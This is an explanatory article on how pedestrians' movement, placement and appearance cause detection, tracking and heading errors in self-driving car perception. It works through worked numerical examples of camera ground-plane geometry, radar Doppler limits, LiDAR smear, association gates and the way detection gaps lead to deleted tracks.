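# How the movement and placement of road users cause perception errors in self-driving cars

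## How a self-driving car detects and tracks people

To drive safely, a self-driving car needs an up-to-date list of the people and vehicles around it, with each one's type, position, size, orientation and speed. Perception is the part of the driving system that builds this list from sensor readings. The software that decides where to drive depends heavily on the list, so errors in it can cause driving mistakes.

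Rain, glare and dirty lenses cause some perception errors. Other road users also cause some, usually unknowingly, by how they move and where they stand. A pedestrian who stops abruptly beside another pedestrian, or waits half hidden behind a van, can briefly disappear from the car's list of detected objects or be listed as something else. An example helps show how the software makes these errors. Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead of the car and crosses the road at 1.4 metres a second, an ordinary walking pace.

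### From sensor readings to a box

The newest cars from the American robotaxi company Waymo carry 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars (Waymo, 2024). The cameras pick up colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, by day or night, and produces a cloud of 3D points. Radar measures distance and speed. Waymo relies on radar and LiDAR when weather limits what the cameras can capture (Waymo, 2026).

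All these sensors work in short cycles, called frames. The cars that recorded data for NVIDIA's *Foundation4D* (2026), a perception model for driving video, took 30 camera images and 10 LiDAR sweeps a second. At 10 frames a second, the woman moves 14 centimetres between frames.

A neural network called the detector reports the objects in each frame. Each detection has a class (such as pedestrian), a confidence score and a bounding box, which represents the object's position, size and heading. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) represents the 3D box as seven numbers, (x, y, z, l, w, h, θ). The first three are the coordinates of the centre, the next three are the length, width and height, and θ is the heading angle seen from above. The woman's box might be centred 20 metres ahead, 3 metres to the left and 0.85 metres above the road. It might measure 0.5 by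 0.6 by 1.7 metres and point to the right.

Systems differ in how they compute the box. Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, can use LiDAR points alone. *3D Obstacle Perception*, part of Apollo's documentation, describes how the software divides a top-down view of the scene into a grid of 512 by 512 cells. For each cell, a neural network estimates whether an object occupies it, where that object's centre lies, and how probable each of four classes is (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or unknown). Cells that point to the same centre form one object, which is labelled with the class that has the highest average probability. The software then discards candidates with a confidence below 0.1 or fewer than three LiDAR points. It fits the smallest possible rectangle around each remaining object's points and takes the object's heading from that rectangle.

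The confidence threshold keeps phantom objects from filling the list of detections. But a pedestrian whose score hovers around the threshold appears in the list in one frame and is missing from the next, even though the laser returns from her body have hardly changed.

*aUToTrack* (Burnett, Samavi and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller system, which a University of Toronto team built for a self-driving competition between universities. The software first finds the pedestrian in the camera image and draws a rectangle around her. Then it groups the LiDAR points that fall inside the rectangle and uses the centre of the best group as her position. The whole process, including tracking, takes 72 milliseconds on ordinary processors, less than the 100 milliseconds each frame lasts.

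### From boxes to a track

In the Toronto system, a detection from a single frame doesn't include the woman's earlier positions or her speed, and the car needs both to judge whether she will be in its lane two seconds later. A tracker therefore links her detections over time into a track, a record with one identity number. In every frame, the tracker predicts each track's current position, matches the new detections to tracks, and uses them to correct the tracks.

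The usual tool for predicting and correcting is the Kalman filter. It holds an estimate of the object's state together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The Toronto filter extrapolates at constant velocity, so the new position is the old position plus velocity times 0.1 seconds. If the track has the woman walking at 1.4 metres a second, the filter puts her 14 centimetres further on. Then the new detection arrives, and the filter corrects the prediction:

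estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

The Kalman gain, K, determines how far the filter moves its estimate from the prediction towards the measurement. If the filter predicts that a pedestrian has moved 14 centimetres and the detector measures 20, a K of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 17 centimetres, and the filter also raises its estimate of her speed. The filter calculates K from the uncertainties of the prediction and the measurement. Both depend on noise settings that engineers choose, and Burnett and colleagues describe their own choice as a compromise. Making the filter smoother reduces the detector jitter it passes on but delays its reaction when a person changes pace. If no detection arrives, the filter keeps predicting without correction and its uncertainty grows with every frame. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) use that growth to gauge how stale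 an estimate is.

Association decides which new detection belongs to which existing track, and at this step the woman's neighbours start to matter. The software scores how well a detection fits a prediction, commonly by the overlap of their two boxes (IoU, for intersection over union). This is the area or volume the boxes share divided by the area or volume they cover together. For example, two squares with sides of 0.6 metres, each roughly the size of a pedestrian seen from above, have an overlap of 1 if they coincide. If one is shifted sideways by 0.3 metres, they share 0.18 square metres out of 0.54, an overlap of one third. If it is shifted by 0.6 metres, the overlap is 0.

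Systems can also match detections to tracks by distance, and many combine several measures. Apollo combines differences in location, direction, box size and number of LiDAR points, among others. It then applies the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the pairing of tracks and detections with the smallest total difference. Autoware, another open-source driving system, sets limits on distance, area and overlap for each class of object, according to its *multi_object_tracker* documentation page.

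The Toronto tracker is simpler. It matches detections to tracks by distance alone, ignoring clothing, colour and build, and searches only within a set radius of each track, called a gate. Burnett and colleagues set the radius to the furthest an object could travel in one frame, which lasts 0.1 seconds. This gives 0.6 metres for a pedestrian moving at up to 6 metres a second and 2 metres for a car at 20 metres a second, though the software then adjusts the radius for cars to their tracked speed. It goes through the tracks in turn, assigning each one the nearest remaining detection inside its gate. Two people who pass within 0.6 metres of each other can therefore each fall inside the other's gate, where a difference of a few centimetres can determine which person is matched to which track.

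The software also needs rules for starting and deleting tracks. In the Toronto system, a detection that matches no existing track starts a provisional one, which the software deletes if it misses a single frame. Once a track is confirmed, the software deletes it only after five consecutive frames without a detection, which is half a second at 10 frames a second. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) describes the general rule as confirming a track after a set number of consecutive detections and removing it after a set number of consecutive misses. The limits vary between systems; Autoware by default keeps a track without detections for 1.0 second.

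The rule is sensible because false detections rarely last and detectors do miss real people for a frame or two. But if the detector misses the woman on the road once while her track is still unconfirmed, the software starts over and takes longer to confirm her as a pedestrian. If a van hides her for 0.6 seconds, the Toronto system deletes her track, and when she reappears it starts a new one with a new number and no history.

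Some newer systems have moved at least partly away from this design. *Foundation4D* finds boxes and velocities with a large neural network but still joins them into tracks with a constant-velocity Kalman filter, the Hungarian algorithm and a distance gate. That tracker runs offline on recordings, so it can use later frames to repair broken tracks, which a car in traffic cannot do. In *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy*, Sun (2025) of Motional, a developer of self-driving cars, describes a single learned model that associates detections, estimates motion, and starts and ends tracks. The model can also wait longer before dropping the track of a hidden object. Sun criticizes the Kalman filter for working only from the immediately preceding state. Motional had seen trackers fail for that reason after detection errors and when one object hid another.

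### From tracks to driving

The tracks then go to trajectory prediction, which estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds, and to planning, which chooses the car's path and speed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version that relies more on learned models. One network fuses camera, LiDAR and radar readings over time into objects and other learned features. Another turns these into forecasts and possible trajectories for the car, and a separate layer checks the chosen trajectory before the car follows it. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says the fusion network has to be quick because "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car.

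An early error in this chain affects the later stages. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) points out that most forecasting models train on clean, annotated movement histories, whereas a real tracker produces histories with jitter, gaps and swapped identities. Errors also persist because a filter that relies partly on its past estimates carries a mistake from one frame into the next.

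*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) measured how sensitive forecasts are to swapped identities by randomly switching the identities of tracks, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Forecasts that relied on tracks got slightly worse at around 1 per cent and drastically worse above 2 per cent. Because the switches were artificial, the experiment does not show how often real trackers make them.

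### The kinds of error

*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) divides perception errors into missed detections, false detections, wrong classifications, wrong measurements of an object's properties, and changes in any of these over time. A slightly finer division is useful for errors that road users cause.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | A detection or class label appears and disappears, or changes, between frames although the object is still there | A man walks behind a row of bollards and drops out of the list every few frames |
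| Misclassification | The object gets the wrong class | A man with a loaded handcart enters the list as a vehicle |
| Position error | The box has the wrong centre | A pedestrian on the kerb appears half a metre into the lane |
| Size error | The box has the wrong dimensions | A couple walking arm in arm get one wide box |
| Heading error | The box points the wrong way | A parked van appears to be pulling out |
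| Identity swap | One object's track passes to another object | Two people brush past each other on a crossing and leave it with each other's tracks |

Flicker, in which a detector briefly loses an object, is common. Taherin and colleagues ran detectors on 200 dashcam clips and filled brief gaps in the output with the box the Kalman filter predicted. Filling the gaps raised their main detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617. The detector had therefore found a fair share of the missed objects moments earlier.

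Wang, Meng and colleagues compared popular 3D detectors on Waymo's public driving data and found no evident correlation between the usual accuracy scores and how stable the detections were from frame to frame. In one of their examples, the bounding box around a stationary vehicle shakes, which leads to a forecast that the vehicle will merge into traffic. Unsteady headings do the most harm with large objects such as vehicles, while unsteady positions and sizes do more harm than headings with pedestrians. When a detection drops out altogether, the planning system gets no sign that anything is missing, which is why *TRIM* (2026), a proposal for monitoring LiDAR detectors, classes missed objects as silent failures.

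Apollo and Autoware both handle changes in a tracked object's class label. Apollo smooths the label over the whole track, using learned probabilities of one class changing to another. Autoware runs a pedestrian filter and a bicycle filter on the same object in parallel, so the track can switch between the two classes.

An identity swap often follows from another error. If flicker removes the detection of one of two neighbouring people for a frame, that person's track may take the other's detection. But a swap can also happen when every detection is correct. In *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*, Wang, Man and colleagues assume genuine images and accurate boxes, so errors can arise only in association. In their example, a car can ignore two pedestrians walking in parallel until a swap combines their histories and the car wrongly predicts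 that one of them will enter its path.

Most of the errors in the table arise like this, in software, after the sensors have measured correctly. In the Toronto system, for example, the laser measures distances correctly, but most of the points come from the side of the detected car that faces the sensor, so their centre can lie a metre or more from the centre of the car. A perfect laser would not reduce this error. Problems can also arise at the sensor, since LiDAR and radar perform worse on some dark or metallic surfaces, as Piazzoni and colleagues note.

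### Movement, placement and appearance

Experiments on these errors often vary several things at once, which makes it easy to confuse three possible causes: movement, placement and appearance. Movement is how a road user's position changes over time, as in a sudden stop, a zigzag or a burst of speed. Placement is where the road user is relative to the car (far off, or in a blind spot) or to other objects (behind a van, or shoulder to shoulder with someone else). Appearance covers clothing and carried objects. Piazzoni and colleagues mention all three among the factors that shape perception errors: slow vehicles are easier to track, detection depends on distance and on how many sensors cover the spot, large objects hide small ones, and colour and material affect the sensor readings.

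A rough way to find the cause of a perception error is to look at each frame separately. If the detector gets the person wrong in a single frame, the cause is placement or appearance. If every frame is fine on its own and the error appears only in the sequence, the cause is movement. These causes can overlap, because people move into positions where they are hard to detect, and someone who crouches has moved but also gives the detector an unfamiliar shape. The test still helps avoid the mistake of treating a printed shirt pattern that defeats a detector as evidence about walking.

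The same steps produce the same sensor readings whether a pedestrian is dodging a puddle or trying to confuse the car. Causing an error deliberately proves that it is possible, but how often it occurs on the street depends on how often people move that way for other reasons.

Not every perception error affects the driving. A system-level failure is a perception error that changes what the car does, such as by causing a needless stop or late braking. Piazzoni and colleagues count an error as critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour. They trace the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 to a perception error that the system handled badly. Misclassifying an obstacle is harmless if the car stops for it anyway. One long gap in detection is somewhat more worrying than several short ones.

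Their simulations also show that detection rate alone can be a poor measure of safety. They had Apollo drive towards a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times with each of three sensor set-ups, adding the perception errors Apollo had made with that set-up on real recordings. The software detected the pedestrian about as often with the camera alone as with LiDAR, but the car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 per cent of the camera runs and in none of the LiDAR runs. The camera set-up had a large position error, so Apollo misjudged where the pedestrian was and did not register that a collision was coming.

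## Why movement can cause errors: sensor geometry and tracking mathematics

Geometry can produce position errors like the one in the camera-only simulations, and simple arithmetic explains several other kinds of error. The calculations below use round numbers for illustration, not measurements. The woman still crosses 20 metres ahead of the car, but she now walks faster, at 1.5 metres a second.

### Cameras and lifted feet

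A single camera image gives the direction of a person but not the distance. To estimate distance, software has to make an assumption, commonly that the road is flat and people stand on it. The bottom of the box that the software draws around a person then marks a spot on the road. More distant spots appear closer to the horizon, so the software can convert the spot's position in the image into a distance in metres.

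If a camera is h metres above the road and has a focal length of f pixels, a spot on the road Z metres away appears f × h / Z pixels below the horizon. With h at 1.5 metres and f at 1,000 pixels, a spot 20 metres away appears 75 pixels below the horizon. To estimate the distance, the software divides f × h by the number of pixels below the horizon.

Now lift the feet by a height d. They appear f × (h − d) / Z pixels below the horizon, but the software still divides f × h by that number, so

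estimated distance = Z × h / (h − d)

If the woman's feet are 0.3 metres off the ground, they appear 60 pixels below the horizon instead of 75, and the software puts her at 25 metres instead of 20. The software calculates her height from her height in pixels and her distance, so a distance that is a quarter too long also makes its estimate of her height a quarter too large, 2.1 metres instead of 1.7.

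| Lowest visible point | Height above the road | Estimated distance (true distance 20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Feet on the road | 0 m | 20.0 m |
| Feet on a kerb | 0.12 m | 21.7 m |
| Feet on a high step, or at the top of a jump | 0.3 m | 25.0 m |
| Knees, with a low wall in front of the lower legs | 0.5 m | 30.0 m |

The last row applies only if the detector draws its box around only the visible part of the body. Many detectors instead learn to estimate the hidden part.

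Jumping also disrupts tracking. Someone who jumps 0.3 metres high is in the air for about half a second. A tenth of a second after take-off, their feet are 19 centimetres up and the estimated distance has grown by 3 metres. A tracker that allows a pedestrian to move up to 0.6 metres between frames, like the Toronto team's, would not match that detection to the existing track. Hopping animals cause the same problem, and reports about kangaroos are discussed with the crash and recall records.

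Several published systems use the ground cue. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) describes a driver-assistance method that estimates the horizon and the camera's height from lane markings, then extends a ray from the camera through the image point until it meets the road. *CamLoc* (2018) locates pedestrians by projecting the position of their feet in the image onto the floor, so its error depends on how accurately the software finds the feet.

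Neural networks can learn to use this cue without being programmed to. *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) examined MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance from one image. The network relied on the vertical position of familiar obstacles in the image and ignored their apparent size. It could also estimate the distance to kinds of objects absent from its training data, but only if they had a strong edge where they touched the ground. This result comes from one older network, so it doesn't show that current camera systems depend on the cue as heavily.

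Even with both feet on the ground, small errors grow quickly with distance. In the example above, one pixel corresponds to 27 centimetres at 20 metres and 1.1 metres at 40. *Vision-based Vehicle Speed Estimation* (2021), a survey, gives the general rule that the error increases with the square of the distance. *Analytical Modeling and Correction of Distance Error in Homography-Based Ground-Plane Mapping* (Szulc and Iwanowski, 2026) derives roughly the same growth for errors in the mapping from image to ground. According to *Object level footprint uncertainty quantification in infrastructure based sensing* (2023), uneven ground can also cause substantial errors, even when engineers have surveyed the camera's height precisely.

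Software can estimate distance from body height instead of the ground cue. If everyone were 1.7 metres tall, a person's height in pixels would give their distance. *Perceiving Humans* (2020) calculated that natural variation in height limits this approach to an error of about 1 metre at 20 metres. A jump barely affects the estimate, but if a woman 20 metres away crouches to a height of 1 metre, software that assumes a height of 1.7 metres places her 34 metres away. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues computed the time to a collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

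LiDAR largely removes the problem because it measures the distance along each beam. A woman jumping 20 metres away returns points at 20 metres, even when her feet are off the ground. *MetricPose* (2026) compared methods of estimating distance in simulation, using a figure 1.12 metres tall, the height of a small child. Even at 5 metres, a method that used the ground misjudged the distance by 82 to 162 centimetres, depending on the camera's height. Measured depth gave the most stable estimates. Lifted feet are therefore mainly a danger for cars that rely on cameras alone.

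### Radar and people who cross

Radar measures speed through the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the sensor. It registers only the part of the motion that lies along the line of sight:

radial speed = v × cos(angle between the motion and the line of sight)

If someone walks straight towards the radar at 1.5 metres a second, it measures their full speed. If they walk at 60 degrees to the line of sight, it measures 0.75 metres a second, and at 90 degrees it measures zero. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a radar system for detecting moving objects, states that Doppler measurements contain no information about sideways motion. The woman in the example starts 3 metres to the left of the car's path, where her radial speed is 0.22 metres a second. It falls to zero as she reaches the middle of the lane, directly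 in front of the car.

This matters more because radar software often sets aside echoes from objects that seem stationary. Much of what a radar picks up is fixed, such as buildings, guardrails and parked cars. In one frame that Fang and colleagues show, 157 of the 262 points left after ordinary processing were static. To filter out such points, software often subtracts the car's own motion from each measured speed and sets aside detections whose remaining speed is below a threshold. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) uses such a threshold and excludes the stationary detections from its analysis. *Radar-Based NLoS Pedestrian Localization for Darting-Out Scenarios Near Parked Vehicles* (2025) looks for pedestrians behind parked cars and treats only moving detections as possible targets. With a threshold of 0.5 metres a second, the woman would be classed as stationary,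 because her measured speed is only 0.22.

RaMOD instead removes the whole range of Doppler speeds that static objects can have when the car is moving, from the car's full speed straight ahead to zero at the side. This also removes some moving road users, mainly those ahead of the car who are travelling in the same direction much more slowly. When the car is moving at 10 metres a second, the software removes anything with a closing speed from 0 to 10. A man walking directly away from the car has a closing speed of 8.5, so the software removes him. The crossing woman has a closing speed of 10.1, just above the range, so whether the software removes her depends on the filter's tolerance.

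A second system from the same group, described in *RadarOSV* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), combines two radars and uses a trained network to estimate the missing sideways speed, mainly from how an object's position changes over 0.2 seconds. An object moving sideways at 2 metres a second travels 0.4 metres in that time, but at a range of 30 metres the finer radar can separate only points at least 0.7 metres apart. In one failure, the system estimated a speed of 1.2 metres a second for a car that was crossing at 5.9. It also sometimes classed pedestrians and creeping cars slower than 2 metres a second as static, more often when the car carrying the radar was moving. These are selected failures, and overall the system recognized 91.3 per cent of 13,306 labelled moving objects as moving.

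Some newer LiDARs also measure Doppler speed but, like radar, can't directly measure sideways speed. *AevaScenes* (2026), a dataset recorded with such sensors, leaves sideways speed for software to estimate. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its review of the field that software has to get sideways motion from changes over time, geometry or other sensors.

Swinging arms and legs help to some extent. They can move faster than the torso and add their own pattern to the echo, known as micro-Doppler, so a leg swinging forward may exceed a speed threshold that the torso stays under. But the same cosine applies to every limb. *Pedestrian Motion Direction Estimation Using Simulated Automotive MIMO Radar* (2018) explains that the pattern consists of the radial speeds of the separate body parts and changes with walking direction. Legs swing mostly along the direction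 of walking, so the signal is weak when someone crosses at a right angle. According to *Motion Classification and Height Estimation of Pedestrians Using Sparse Radar Data* (2021), most automotive radars also reduce the echo to a few points, though the speeds of those points oscillate in a similar way.

As a result, the car can miss a pedestrian, treat her as part of the street, or misjudge her speed and heading. A car with working cameras and LiDAR may still detect her when her radar echo is weak.

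### LiDAR smear

A car keeps moving while its spinning LiDAR completes a turn. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* gives the example of a car on a highway at 30 metres a second. Its LiDAR makes 20 turns a second and moves 1.5 metres during each one, so the raw points show a distorted street.

Motion compensation corrects this. Each laser point has a timestamp, so the software can estimate where the car was and which way it faced at that instant, often with the help of an inertial sensor. It then recalculates the point's position as if the LiDAR had measured every point from one place. *NM-LIO* (2026) uses the sensor's position at the last point of the scan. Detectors depend on this step. When *Fooling LiDAR Perception* added random errors to the car's estimated trajectory, a detector's average precision on the cars easiest to detect fell from 47.4 to 5.7 per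 cent.

The correction accounts for the car's motion but not for the motion of other road users. *SMORE* (2024) notes that distortion from other moving objects remains in essentially all driving datasets. Within a single scan, this distortion is usually negligible for a pedestrian. A person half a metre wide at 10 metres takes up 0.8 per cent of the full circle, so the laser passes over her in 0.8 milliseconds. At 1.5 metres a second, she moves 1.2 millimetres in that time. The distortion is much larger if she is where the scan begins and ends, because the laser then measures one side of her body a tenth of a second after the other, and she moves 15 centimetres in between.

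A fast vehicle can move several metres between a LiDAR frame and a slower sensor's measurement. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) shows a vehicle travelling at 32.1 metres a second whose bounding box from the nearest LiDAR frame was 8.6 metres from its position when the radar beam passed over it.

A pedestrian's points smear when software merges several scans, which it does because distant objects return few points in any one scan. *Efficient 3D Perception on Multi-Sweep Point Cloud with Gumbel Spatial Pruning* (2024) gives ten scans as the typical choice, which cover about 0.4 seconds at 25 scans a second. Five scans at 10 a second cover the same time, because there are four gaps of 0.1 seconds between them. Motion compensation lines up buildings and parked cars, but a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second leaves a trail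 of 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 metres. A box around all her points would be 1.1 metres long instead of 0.5, with its centre 0.3 metres behind her.

*Dynamic 3D Scene Analysis by Point Cloud Accumulation* (2022) shows this smearing of moving objects along their paths in LiDAR data. *Ego-Motion Estimation and Dynamic Motion Separation from 3D Point Clouds* (Palmer, Krüger and colleagues, 2023) shows it in radar data, where a bicycle in five merged scans had a tail of points outside its box. Within 30 metres, merging five scans instead of using one raised the average precision of 3D detection from 30.0 to 35.1 per cent. Beyond 30 metres, ten scans gave only 10.2 per cent, but moving each object's old points forward using its labelled motion raised this to 15.4. The same correction slightly lowered the scores for boxes seen from above, so the smear wasn't the only thing limiting the detector.

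Software usually attaches a time to every merged point, so a detector can learn that the older points belong behind a moving person, rather than drawing a box around the whole trail. The training data probably contain many of the regular trails that steady walkers leave. Someone who turns back halfway leaves a short, dense clump that looks more like a person standing still. *Foundation4D* moves each person's old points to the person's current position when it prepares training data. This solves the problem only if the software already knows how the person moved, and a car in traffic has to work that out from the same points.

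### Partial views and close neighbours

A laser beam stops at the first surface it hits, so a van or another pedestrian can hide most of a person from the sensor. Greater distance and a lower posture further reduce the number of points a person returns. If a LiDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, neighbouring points at 40 metres are 14 centimetres apart horizontally and 28 centimetres apart vertically. A standing adult at that distance returns about 22 points, or about 12 if she crouches to 0.9 metres. If she stands behind a parked car with only her head and shoulders showing, she returns about 5, close to the minimum of three that Apollo requires.

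Piazzoni and colleagues checked how an object's visibility affects its detection when they built their error model for Apollo. They grouped objects by position around the car and by how much of each object was visible, using four levels of visibility. Detection rates were generally higher for less hidden objects across the whole area around the car.

A detector can find a partly hidden object and still draw the wrong box around it. If a van covers the left half of a person 0.5 metres wide, a box fitted to the visible points is half as wide as it should be, and its centre is 12.5 centimetres too far to the right. A detector that has learned the usual size of a pedestrian can extend the box to full width, but it may extend it on the wrong side.

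Road users who are close together cause the opposite error, in which the software merges them into one object. The software groups laser points into the same object when the gap between them is below a set limit. With a limit of 0.3 metres, two people 0.2 metres apart become one object 1.2 metres wide, centred on the gap between them. Each person is then 0.35 metres from where the car places them, and the car may no longer class an object that wide as a pedestrian. A tighter limit separates the two people but can split one person into two objects, for example a man and the suitcase he is pulling.

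Radar merges people and vehicles that are much farther apart. One of the two radars in *RadarOSV* cannot separate objects at the same range that are less than about 14 degrees apart, which is 5 metres at a distance of 20 metres. In one recorded failure, the system estimated an oncoming car's speed at 5.3 metres per second instead of 14.0, close to the 5.5 of the car next to it. In another, it merged a car with the large vehicle right beside it. Radar may merge a pedestrian with a parked van beside them in the same way.

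Camera detectors can lose one of two neighbours even after finding both. Many detectors propose several boxes for each object and then delete the surplus, a step known as non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score and removes others that overlap it by more than a set limit. Suppose two people of equal size appear in boxes of width w, and one stands a distance s to the side of the other:

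overlap = (w − s) / (w + s)

With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box whenever s is less than a third of w, or 17 centimetres for boxes 0.5 metres wide. If two people walk side by side towards the car, the software keeps both boxes, but if one walks almost directly behind the other, it may list only one person. This is often harmless because the car has to stop for the person in front anyway. It becomes dangerous when the two separate and the software lists the second person late, with no record of their earlier movement.

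RaMOD still includes this deletion step. Recent versions of the YOLO family of camera detectors can work without it, and transformer-based detectors predict one set of boxes directly, as Taherin and colleagues describe. Even without this step, one person can still hide another from the camera.

### Scores that hover at the threshold

Flicker can occur without large movement. If the threshold is 0.50 and the woman's score is 0.52, a drop of 0.03 removes her from the list. According to Taherin and colleagues, the causes of such drops include partial occlusion, changes in light, motion blur and changes in size.

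Even a small shift in the image can change a score, because convolutional neural networks repeatedly shrink the picture, often by keeping one value out of every two. Suppose one row of values is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge of a leg. If the network keeps the first, third and fifth values, it keeps the edge. But if the leg moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and the network discards the edge. Blurring the row first, so that each value becomes half itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, reduces the effect. The network then keeps a single 0.5 in the first case and two values of 0.25 in the second.

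Real networks process many overlapping features at once, so losing one edge rarely changes the outcome. A distant pedestrian provides fewer of these features. At 60 metres, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is 28 pixels high in the image. After a network has shrunk the image sixteen-fold, she is less than two cells tall. Her position on the grid also changes as she moves. At 20 metres, walking across the camera's view shifts her by 2.5 pixels between frames at 30 frames a second.

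A change of pose can lower the score for longer. A network learns what pedestrians look like from its training images. A person who bends down to tie a shoelace changes quickly from a tall, narrow shape to a short, wide one. If the training images contain few people in that position, the person's score may drop and stay low until they stand up.

Recent detectors of different designs all flickered in the dashcam tests by Taherin and colleagues, which covered two convolutional YOLO models and a transformer, RF-DETR-Large. In 61 per cent of the frames on which YOLO26x ran, at least one confirmed object had no matching detection. The figure was 56 per cent for each of the other two models. These are percentages of frames, not objects, and a busy street has many objects that can go missing. Some of the unmatched objects were probably hidden behind something else rather than missed by the detector.

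### Why long gaps matter more than frequent ones

Whether flicker causes the software to delete a track depends on how the misses are spread over time. Suppose the detector misses the woman in 20 per cent of frames, and the software, like the Toronto system, deletes her track after five misses in a row.

If each miss is independent of the last, a run of misses rarely reaches five frames. About 16 runs begin during a 10-second crossing of 100 frames, and each has a 1 in 625 chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) of reaching five. The software would lose her track about once in 39 such crossings.

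Real misses tend to come in groups, since whatever hid the woman in one frame is usually still there in the next. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026) models this by treating an object as either present or dropped in each frame. If gaps last b frames on average, a dropped object stays dropped in the next frame with probability 1 − 1/b. With an average gap of five frames and the same overall miss rate of 20 per cent as before, the woman stays missing with probability 0.8 after each miss. About four gaps begin in 100 frames, and each has a 41 per cent chance of lasting at least five frames, so the software would lose her track once or twice per crossing on average.

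The lane-change model assumes this grouping for realism, and its numbers don't come from observed gaps. Piazzoni and colleagues built the same kind of two-state model from Apollo's output on real recordings, with separate probabilities for different positions and levels of visibility. In their model, too, the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the software detected it in the previous frame.

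Waiting longer before deleting an object helps less when misses are grouped. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. If misses were independent, about 1 run in 390,000 would last long enough for deletion, but with the grouped misses above, 17 per cent of gaps would. In the paper's example, five more misses lead to a crash with a stopped car ahead.

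Losing track of an object can delay braking even after the object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated highway driving in which the vehicle ahead vanished from the object list for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars collided in 27.3 per cent of runs. The study introduced these gaps deliberately, so its results don't show how often they occur.

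Scattered missed detections do more harm before the software has established a track. If it needs three detections in a row to confirm a pedestrian and starts again after any miss, a miss rate of 20 per cent raises the average wait from three frames to almost five. This delay matters more for someone who has just stepped out from behind a van, when the car has little time to react, than for someone the car has already tracked for several seconds.

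### Heading from small steps

A car seen from above is long and narrow, so its outline reveals most of its heading, but a pedestrian's outline is close to round. The woman's box measures 0.5 by 0.6 metres, and a swinging arm can make the shorter side the longer one. If software takes her heading from the box, that change turns the heading by 90 degrees. Software can instead use the direction from her last position to her current one.

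That direction is unreliable over a single frame. At 1.5 metres a second she moves 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If noise shifts her detected position sideways by 10 centimetres, the apparent heading is off by

arctan(0.10 / 0.15) = 34 degrees

The heading error is larger for slower people. At 0.5 metres a second, the same noise shifts the measured heading by 63 degrees, and for someone standing still, the measured direction is entirely noise. Measuring over one second reduces the woman's heading error to 4 degrees, but when she turns, the measured heading takes up to a second to match her new direction.

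The *RadarOSV* recordings contain a version of this error with vehicles, in which two cars moving at 2.4 and 1.5 metres a second received direction arrows more than 45 degrees off. The radar measured their motion along the line of sight well, but the system had to infer their sideways motion from small changes in position. For a pedestrian at the kerb, an error of 34 degrees can be enough for the system to confuse walking along the road with walking into it.

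### Turns and stops

If the woman stops instantly, a constant-velocity filter's next prediction is 15 centimetres too far ahead. If she turns around and walks back at the same speed, the error is 30 centimetres, because the filter predicts 15 centimetres of forward movement and she moves 15 centimetres back.

The error then grows for a moment, because the filter corrects its speed estimate only gradually. Suppose it moves the position halfway towards each new detection and changes the speed by 2 metres a second for every metre of difference. The woman turns at position zero, with her old direction counted as positive:

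| Time after the turn | True position | Predicted position | Difference | Speed estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −0.15 m | +0.15 m | 0.30 m | +0.9 m/s |
| 0.2 s | −0.30 m | +0.09 m | 0.39 m | +0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 s | −0.45 m | −0.09 m | 0.36 m | −0.6 m/s |
| 0.4 s | −0.60 m | −0.33 m | 0.27 m | −1.1 m/s |
| 0.5 s | −0.75 m | −0.58 m | 0.17 m | −1.5 m/s |

For the first 0.2 seconds after she turns, the track still has her walking in her old direction. Forecasting her position by extending the track makes the error much larger. At 0.1 seconds, the forecast would put her 1.8 metres further along her old path two seconds later, when she will be more than 3 metres back the other way. The car may brake unnecessarily if she has turned back towards the kerb, or brake late if she was nearly at the kerb and has turned back into the road. These numbers depend on the gains chosen,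 and measurements on real walkers show how large the lag is in practice.

The problem remains even with more elaborate motion models. Taherin and colleagues included acceleration in their filter, but they warn that its predictions can still drift when a pedestrian abruptly moves sideways at a crosswalk. The filter's uncertainty estimate is a poor indicator of this drift. With their fixed noise settings, it depends only on the time since the last detection, so it grows at the same rate for a parked car and a running child.

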